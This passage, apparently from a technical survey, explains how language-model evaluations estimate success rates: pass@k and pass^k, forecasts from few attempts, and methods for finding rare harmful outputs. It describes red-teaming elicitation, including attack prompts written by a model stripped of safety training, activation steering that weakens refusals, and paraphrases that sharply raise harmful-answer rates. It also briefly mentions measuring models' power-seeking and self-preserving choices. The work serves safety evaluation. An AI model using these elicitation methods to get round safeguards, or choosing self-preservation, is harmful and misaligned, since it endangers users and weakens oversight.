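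Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely but don't rule them out. A correct answer that comes up by luck once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts. This casts doubt on one of Brown and colleagues' most striking results, in which Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the mathematics test MATH. Only the final answer counted, and many of those answers are short numbers, so luck may explain a good part of the rise.

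Brown and colleagues did check for lucky answers, but with a stronger model and easier problems. They read 105 chains of reasoning that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answers marked correct on grade-school mathematics, and 96 were sound. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound. Three of the other four came from a single problem whose answer key was wrong, and the model matched the key by making a mistake. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the benchmark counted the problem as one it couldn't solve.

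Repeated attempts also accumulate grading errors. If a test suite wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, an impossible task has a 63% chance of counting as solved after 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same code, but removing those issues hardly changed their findings. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed when a task requires many correct steps.

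### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An attacker needs to break into a network only once, but a company that uses a model to process refunds needs it to be right every time. Evaluators therefore also report the chance that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k. For a task with success probability p per attempt, this is pᵏ, and the unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

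This estimate is also noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, which gives a pass@8 of 100% and an estimated 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, and one fewer would have lowered it to zero. The estimator works well when averaged over many tasks, but a figure like 2.2% for a single task means little.

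The largest recent comparison is by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated user, and a program checks that the final database contains exactly the required changes, which leaves little room for lucky guesses. Five of the models show how far the two measures can diverge:

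| Model | Average success rate of one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with the same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 75% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 18% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, do about equally well on a single attempt. When one success in 20 attempts is enough, Kimi-K3 leads by 23 points and has the highest coverage of all 18 models. But GPT-6 Astra solves more than three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. For most models, Li and colleagues' published all-20 rates are a few points higher than those in the table because they are averages of (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of successful attempts. This formula gives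 some credit for a task that the model solved 19 times.

Some of the inconsistency doesn't come from the models. The simulated user's wording varies between attempts, and Li and colleagues count technical errors as failures. A single crash can keep a model from succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task, but it rarely affects whether the model succeeds at least once.

GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt at three quarters of the tasks. More attempts with the same setup would probably solve few of the 147 tasks it never solved, and a tester looking for the upper end of its capability would do better to change the prompt or the scaffold.

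A model's consistency depends on the work, however. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu et al., 2026) tested eleven models on filling in audit spreadsheets, with eight attempts at each of 45 tasks. A spreadsheet passed only if it met every applicable criterion, about ten on average. GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of the time, solving 76% of the tasks at least once but only 13% all eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best on all three measures, with 69%, 87% and 44%. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Averaged over the eleven models, the pass rate was 95% for checking that journal entries were complete and 4% for accounts receivable. If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5.5, its 69% pass rate would have been enough to solve practically all of them at least once in eight attempts, rather than 87%.

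The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two agents. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini agent solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while a Claude Opus agent solved 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. The Gemini agent's two-task lead on the first measure could easily be chance, but the Claude Opus agent's six-task lead on the second is harder to attribute to chance. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three right on 31%.

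Extra money can sometimes be better spent on higher reasoning effort than on more attempts. Huang and colleagues ran their main tests of GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, where an attempt cost $2.96. Three attempts cost $8.88, and at least one passed on 65% of the tasks, but someone would still have to pick out the correct spreadsheet. A single attempt at maximum effort cost $8.27 and passed 71% of the time.

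## Can a few attempts per task predict what thousands would achieve?

GPT-6 Astra cost $2.96 per attempt on audit spreadsheets, so 1,000 attempts at each of the 45 tasks would cost about $133,000. Evaluators would rather pay for ten or a hundred attempts per task and use them to forecast the results of more attempts. The unbiased estimator of pass@k works only when k is no larger than the number of recorded attempts per task, so they need another method for these forecasts.

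### Extending a straight line

The simplest method is to plot pass@k on logarithmic axes for the values of k that the evaluator can measure, fit a straight line and extend it. In the version that Kazdan and colleagues tested, the logarithm of pass@k is a linear function of the logarithm of k, so the predicted pass@k can exceed 100%. For example, if pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 80%, pass@k grows by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold increase in k, and the line predicts 128% for 1,000 attempts.

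Schaeffer and colleagues use Brown and colleagues' formula, in which −log(pass@k) falls as a power of k. Its predictions can't exceed 100%, and from the same two measurements it predicts 93%. The impossible forecasts therefore come from only one kind of line, but both kinds share some other problems.

The plotted points violate ordinary regression's assumptions that they are independent and equally precise. They are not independent because they all come from the same attempts. For a single task, the pass@k estimate for every k is calculated from the same number of successes, so plotting more values of k adds no information beyond that number. Precision also varies a lot. With ten attempts at a task whose true success rate is 10%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points for pass@1 and 48 percentage points for pass@10.

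The failure rate may also not yet follow a power law at the values of k that the evaluator can test. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of a failure rate with two terms, A/k^α + B/k^β, where A is much larger than B but α is larger than β. Take 0.5/k + 0.02/k^0.2. The second term is only 4% of the first at k = 1, but it overtakes the first after about 56 attempts and is ten times as large at 1,000. An evaluator who stops at ten attempts per task therefore fits a line mostly to the first term, although the second dominates at large k.

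### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Since the average curve depends on how success rates are spread across the tasks, a forecaster can estimate that spread instead. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by sorting tasks into bins and fitting a distribution to the share in each bin. Ten attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, because both nearly always produce ten failures, but they do show what share of the tasks is that hard. On synthetic data, this method's estimate of the power-law exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit.

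Schaeffer and colleagues forecast only the exponent. When Kazdan and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, extended the method to forecast pass@k itself, its forecasts were consistently too low at large k because of how it binned success rates. In a simulation of 10,000 tasks with evenly spread success rates, the method assigned too many tasks a rate near zero.

Kazdan and colleagues' replacement works directly with the counts. It assumes that each task's success rate comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The chance of s successes in b attempts is then

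P(s) = C(b, s) · B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the recorded counts most likely, and the forecast failure rate after k attempts is B(α, β + k)/B(α, β). For large k it falls in proportion to k^(−α), so α is also the exponent of the power law.

The formula allows a different number of attempts for each task, so the evaluator can give harder tasks more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, and break ties in favour of the task with the fewest attempts. Until every task has been solved once, this is the same as Meir and colleagues' strategy of giving each unsolved task one attempt per round.

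A simulated benchmark of 100 tasks shows the benefit of the adaptive rule. Half the tasks have a 30% success rate and half are impossible, so pass@1000 is 50%. When attempts are spread evenly, the Beta-Binomial forecast is too high because a few failures per task aren't enough to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. With the adaptive rule, the forecast quickly approaches the true value as the budget grows.

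The main test used public records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering competitive programming, mathematics and harmful requests, with three to six models for each. The forecasting methods were given at most 10,000 attempts in total, or fewer than 100 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000. The straight-line fit often predicted success rates above 100%, and Kazdan and colleagues capped these forecasts at 100% before computing the errors. Their own method came closest to the recorded values across the models and datasets. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its rivals', which makes its typical error roughly a third as large. The researchers couldn't isolate how much of this improvement came from adaptive sampling, so the evidence for adaptive sampling comes mainly from simulations.

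Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also had good results with a Beta-Binomial fit in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for their baseline.

A Beta distribution assigns no tasks a success rate of exactly zero, so a forecast based on it always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even if the model will never solve some of the tasks. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues consider adding a group of tasks with a success rate of zero (zero inflation) and find this particularly informative when many tasks have success rates near zero.

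### Why more tasks don't settle the question

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more tasks generally doesn't remove the need to choose a distribution.

With n attempts per task, all the data consist of the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes. The expected share with c successes is the average over tasks of C(n, c)·pᶜ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ, which is a polynomial of degree n in the success rate p. These shares therefore reveal the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, known as the first n moments of the distribution, and nothing more. The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ. For k = 3 this expands to

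average of (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3·(average of p) + 3·(average of p²) − (average of p³)

Two attempts per task are enough to estimate every term except the last, the average of p³. Testing a million more tasks twice each would make the estimated averages of p and p² more precise, but it still wouldn't determine the average of p³.

Suppose a very large benchmark gets two attempts per task, and 37.5% of the tasks produce no successes, 25% produce one and 37.5% produce two. Each of the following benchmarks would give exactly these counts:

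| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on a third of the tasks, 75% on the rest | 50% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Beta distribution with both parameters ½ | 50% | 62.5% | 94.4% |
| 100% on a third of the tasks, 25% on the rest | 50% | 62.5% | Over 99.99% |

The Beta-Binomial method would choose the middle row and forecast 94.4%. The other two rows fit the data just as well and are the extremes, so the counts are compatible with anything between 66.7% and almost 100%. Statisticians call this range the identified interval, meaning the answers that remain possible however many tasks the evaluator tests in the same way.

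Singh and Singh's own example uses 64 attempts per task. In one benchmark, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The other has only 33 different success rates, the lowest about 0.13%, which they chose with a standard numerical integration technique so that all 64 moments match. The two benchmarks produce identical counts. After 10,000 attempts, the first still has one task in 10,000 unsolved, while the second has roughly one in 100 million. The second benchmark's failure rate eventually falls exponentially because it has no success rates below 0.13%.

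The exponent of the power law is also unreliable when estimated from a few attempts per task. Singh and Singh construct two smooth distributions with the same counts. Doubling the attempts eventually halves the failure rate under one distribution and quarters it under the other. The estimated exponent therefore depends partly on the chosen family of curves.

In exceptional cases, pass@1 and pass@2 determine pass@k for every k. If pass@1 is exactly 50% and pass@2 is exactly 75%, every task must have a success rate of 50%, because any variation between tasks would lower pass@2. The theorem also applies only to pooled counts from tasks drawn at random. On a fixed list of tasks, each task's own attempts provide information about its success rate, although 16 failures in a row hardly distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero.

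The limit on moments is an old result in statistics. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) reviews it and cites work from 1963. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) models the same problem as tossing many biased coins t times each, and shows that when t is small compared with the number of coins, the estimated distribution of biases has an error of order 1/t. For 16 attempts, that is about 6 percentage points of success rate. This error matters little for pass@1, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly solve a task with a 6% success rate and would never solve one with a rate of zero. Having few attempts per question also limits forecasts of majority-vote accuracy, and *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives bounds on that accuracy from two calls per question.

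### A bound that needs only one number

Singh and Singh also give a simple bound. If a share u of the tasks is unsolved after n attempts each, the share still unsolved after a larger number k lies between u^(k/n) and u.

The upper limit holds because further attempts can't undo a success. For the lower limit, if a task's chance of failing n times in a row is X, its chance of failing k times in a row is X^(k/n). This function curves upward, so for a given average of X, the average of X^(k/n) is lowest when all the tasks are equally hard.

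If 30% of the tasks in a test are unsolved after 16 attempts each, then, ignoring sampling noise, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is between 0.3^62.5 (about 2 × 10⁻³³) and 30%. Pass@1000, the share of tasks solved within 1,000 attempts, is therefore between 70% and almost 100%. The low end applies if the model can never solve the remaining tasks, and the high end applies if every task has a success rate of about 7% per attempt.

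The full set of counts can usually narrow this range. If every task had a success rate of 7.3%, the model would average just over one success per task in 16 attempts. An evaluator who saw many tasks with 15 or 16 successes could therefore rule that case out.

### How wide the interval is on real data

Singh and Singh calculated the identified interval from Brown and colleagues' public data on two Llama 3 models, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They treated the recorded success frequencies as the true rates and calculated the success counts that an unlimited supply of such problems would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. Then they found the lowest and highest failure rates at 1,000 attempts that were consistent with those counts.

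| Benchmark and model | Share unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range allowed by 16 attempts | Range allowed by 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per task, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts is between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. The ratio is 2,612 for the larger model on MATH, where the possible values of pass@1000 span 7.5 percentage points. On CodeContests the ratio is only 1.5, but pass@1000 could be anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, so there is more uncertainty about how many problems the model can solve.

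Sixty-four attempts nearly close the gap in all four cases, and GSM8K shows how this can happen. Only one of its 127 problems had a success rate below 20%, and the model solved that one 13 times in 10,000. The model is almost certain to solve any problem with a rate above 20% at least once in 64 attempts, so a problem it never solves is almost always a hard one like this.

When n attempts per task are used to predict the results of k, most of the difficulty comes from tasks with success rates between 1/k and 1/n, which are seldom solved in n attempts but usually are in k. For 16 and 1,000 attempts, those are rates from 0.1% to about 6%. The width of the prediction interval also depends on the easy tasks. In a simulated benchmark, Singh and Singh kept nine hard tasks the same and changed only the success rates of the 119 easy ones, and the interval's relative width with 16 attempts changed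 by a factor of 28. This happens because the pooled counts combine successes and failures from all the tasks, so the easy ones can make the hard ones easier or harder to detect. Kazdan and colleagues reason that telling a 25% task from a 75% one gives almost no information about pass@k at high k. That is right about the two tasks' own contributions, but their success rates can still affect the estimate through the pooled counts.

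The narrow ranges in the last column also assume that the counts are known exactly, which is impossible with a test of 128 problems. At standard 16-digit precision, the calculation for 64 attempts failed on all four datasets, and Singh and Singh had to use 120 digits. They also simulated tests of realistic size with 16 attempts per task and applied the simple bound with an allowance for sampling noise. For the smaller model on MATH, the typical 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at 1,000 attempts ran from practically zero to 42%. A method that used the full counts would do better, but they haven't implemented one.

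### Checking the Beta-Binomial forecast

If all 10,000 attempts at a task fail, its true success rate is still unknown. One convention uses the observed rate of zero, which treats the task as impossible. Another, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a success and half a failure to each task's record. This gives the task an estimated success rate of 0.5/10,001, or about 1 in 20,000.

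Singh and Singh used the Jeffreys convention to check Beta-Binomial forecasts from 64 attempts per task, again assuming an unlimited number of tasks:

| Benchmark and model | Estimated share unsolved after 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta-Binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
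| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate after 1,000 attempts is too low by a factor of about 210 compared with the central estimate, and by more than 85 compared with the bottom of the interval. A smooth curve with two parameters can't fit both 126 fairly easy problems and a single very hard one. The error in pass@1000 is only 0.2 points, though, with a forecast of 99.999% and an estimate of 99.8%. The largest error in pass@1000 is about 4 points, on CodeContests.

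The forecast is good enough for someone who wants a rough figure for the share of problems a model can solve in 1,000 attempts, but it would be dangerous for someone who relies on nearly every problem being solved. It overstates what the model can do on GSM8K and understates it on the other three datasets. Understating is the worse mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities.

The convention for handling problems with no recorded success matters most on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had none. If all 87 are impossible, 71.3% of the problems remain unsolved at 1,000 attempts and the Beta-Binomial forecast looks accurate. Under the Jeffreys convention, the forecast falls outside the interval. Nobody knows which convention is closer to the truth for these problems.

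### What a forecast can be worth

Singh and Singh accept that forecasts from the Beta-Binomial model or the power law can be useful, especially if they have predicted attempts that the forecaster held back. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts have done this, which is a good reason to prefer their method to a straight line. But this shows only that the Beta distribution suited those problems and models. A new benchmark may contain a cluster of very hard tasks, like the one problem in GSM8K, and a few attempts may not reveal it.

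When evaluators estimate results for more attempts than they made, Singh and Singh ask them to report three things: the exact quantity being estimated and the sampling method, the identified interval or a confidence region, and any model-based forecast with its assumptions and its accuracy on held-back attempts. The simple bound makes a rough version of the second item easy to supply. A reader who sees "forecast 95%, compatible range 70% to 100%" can tell how much of the 95% comes from the forecasting model.

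Measuring pass@1000 can take far fewer than 1,000 attempts per task, because an evaluator who needs only that figure can stop each task at its first success. On MATH with the smaller Llama model, the failure rate is 33% after 16 attempts and 6.7% after 1,000. If the rate falls roughly as a power law between those points, stopping early reduces the average to about 110 attempts per task. On CodeContests, it saves less than 30% of the attempts, because the model fails more than 70% of the tasks all 1,000 times.

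## How can a success too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed once in a million attempts, and a million people may try. The test results alone can't show whether its success rate is one in a million or zero. Methods for estimating rare successes therefore use other evidence, such as how likely each prompt was to work or how often an altered version of the model succeeds.

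### The Gumbel-tail method

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and none produces an unwanted behaviour. The developer wants to know whether any of the next 100,000 prompts of the same kind, sent by users, will produce it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast this from the failed prompts' elicitation probabilities, meaning the chance that each prompt produces the behaviour on a single try. Two prompts can both fail the test even though one produces the behaviour once in 500 tries and the other once in ten million.

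The evaluator starts by estimating the elicitation probability p of each of the m test prompts. This usually takes many sampled answers per prompt, but if the behaviour is writing one fixed sentence, a single calculation gives the model's exact probability of writing it. Each p is then converted to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p (all logarithms here are natural). The evaluator ranks the scores and assigns the i-th highest the value i/(m + 1), an estimate of S, the share of all such prompts that would score higher. The last step is to fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

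log S ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. If the maxima of the scores follow the Gumbel type, one of the three possible types in extreme value theory, S falls roughly exponentially in the far tail, so its logarithm is close to a straight line.

The score that one prompt in n exceeds has S = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

−log n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(log n + b)/a

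Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula, which is a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form. The evaluator then converts ψ back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). Combining the two formulas gives −log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a), so −log p falls as a power of the number of prompts.

Now suppose the line passes through two points: one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. Between them, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. The method assumes that it falls by the same factor for every further tenfold increase in n:

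| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A straight line through log p itself would give 100% for the 1-in-100,000 prompt and an impossible 10,000% for the 1-in-a-million prompt. With the sign in the printed formula, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

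Reading the same line in the other direction gives an estimate of how common dangerous prompts are. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would work at least 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts works when each is used once. This risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because many small chances add up.

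### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to reply with one fixed sentence containing that information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared these forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Their baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores (a log-normal fit to −log p) instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores.

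They report errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but about 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error was smaller with larger tests, falling from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

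The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal ones 72% of the time. The log-normal method fits its curve mostly to ordinary prompts, which contain little information about the most dangerous ones.

Because a model can give the same information in many different words, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that looked for a key term instead of a fixed sentence. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the term. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. However, these forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much larger than those for fixed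 sentences, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions). Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When they averaged the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

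The forecasts were less useful for choosing between two models to write attack prompts on a fixed budget. They identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the one that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Where the line goes wrong

Only ten points determine the line, so small errors in them grow quickly. If the elicitation probability of the 1-in-1,000 prompt in the example were about a third as large, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. If it were three times as large, the forecast would rise to 6.4%.

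Schwarzer and Niekum separate this kind of noise from errors caused by the shape of the tail. The noise tends to push forecasts up. The method assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001, but the score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. For the tenth highest, the figures are one in 100 and one in 105. The method therefore treats the top score as much more common than it typically is, which makes scores appear to rise too quickly with rarity. This may explain why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Assigning slightly different rarities to the ranked scores removes the average bias but not the noise.

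The tail may also curve, which would make the forecast too high if scores grow more slowly with rarity than a straight line predicts, and too low if they grow faster. A more serious problem arises when the test contains none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, that kind makes up one in a hundred million prompts, so a test of a million would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test would then come from the wrong kind of prompt.

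Real data can produce the same error. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. Jones and colleagues' prompts came from one set of instructions per request, so they were probably more alike than what real users type. Their 34% may therefore be too optimistic for ordinary traffic.

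Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. Developers can do this, but an outside tester has to test the model as it is.

These forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for customers who keep asking the same sort of question, but an attacker who reads a refusal and rewrites the prompt will soon be using prompts from outside that distribution, and deliberately optimised prompts can succeed more often than any forecast based on random draws would predict. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt. They checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test's size. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts,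 but nobody has checked this.

### Measuring a small probability directly

The Gumbel-tail method needs at least ten prompts with a measurable elicitation probability. If a prompt never succeeds in 100 samples, its estimated probability is zero and its score is minus infinity, so it can't be used to fit the line.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how often behavior that is absent from a small test appears in a larger one. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

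Another model judged the answers, so some of these requests may count only because of judging errors. The Olmo result suggests such errors were rare. Even if all of Olmo's flagged answers were wrongly flagged, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. At the same rate on Llama's answers, judging errors would account for about 18% of the requests, far below 74%.

Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They sample answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model writes answer x with probability P(x) and the altered one with probability Q(x), the estimate is

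p ≈ average of h(x) · P(x)/Q(x), over answers x from the altered model

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered one gives it once in five. Among 500 ordinary samples, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Each counts for 1/2,000 on average, so the estimate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000.

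Angell and colleagues use activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. They find a direction in those activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it so that the model refuses less.

Altering the model too much makes the estimate unreliable, because P(x)/Q(x) is the product of the ratios for every token in the answer. If the original model is 5% less likely than the altered one to write each of 200 tokens, the ratio is about 1/29,000. If it is 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000. A few answers with huge ratios can determine the average. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' predictions, or by switching to the original model after the opening tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

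The method's estimates match those from ordinary sampling but use 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also works for excessive agreement with the user and made-up facts, two failures that don't involve refusals.

The comparison can't check the smallest estimates, though. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer yields one on average in the 10,000 ordinary samples, and Angell and colleagues leave out requests that yield none. Some of their estimates are far smaller, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, and have no independent check.

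Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on more than 300 events with verifiable probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. They alter the model through further training, which requires no examples of the rare event. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, partly because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

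If an event can be produced in several ways and the altered model finds only some of them, importance sampling can give estimates that are mostly too low and occasionally far too high. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require training an altered model. It repeatedly makes small changes to an answer, keeps those that move it towards the event, and corrects for the bias this introduces. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never found any.

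A precise estimate for one prompt can be a poor guide to how the model responds when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most effective paraphrase. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the rise, but new samples confirmed that it was large. Across 100 requests, the share that produced a harmful answer within 100 samples rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the most effective paraphrase.

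Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities that the Gumbel-tail method needs. Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast with F(x)ⁿ, taking F from the estimates for 30% of the paraphrases and predicting the highest values among the rest. The forecast was accurate, but they split the paraphrases at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The measured F also can't predict a probability higher than those used to measure it, which is the main reason to fit a line instead.

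Activation steering and further training both require the model's weights. A developer can use them on its own models, but outside testers usually can't use them on closed ones.

### Milestones and expert help on long tasks

An agent working on a long task may take hundreds of actions, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate small success rates on such tasks. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods during MATS, a research training programme, and describe them in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

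The milestone method divides a task into stages and tests each stage separately. For the second stage, the agent starts from a state in which someone has already completed the first stage correctly, and so on. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × …

Suppose a task has three stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.1%. A hundred complete attempts have a 90% chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each stage produce about ten successes per stage. Multiplying the three stage rates then estimates the overall rate with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for the complete attempts. The total work is similar because each stage attempt covers only part of the task.

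If the agent can't get past a stage, the expert best-of-N method brings in a human expert. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, ranked by how likely it was to write them, and the expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the i-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

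Højmark and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with the actual success rates on ten tasks, mostly adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 complete attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone. When an attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result in the expected order, the true rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method's estimates were consistently too low.

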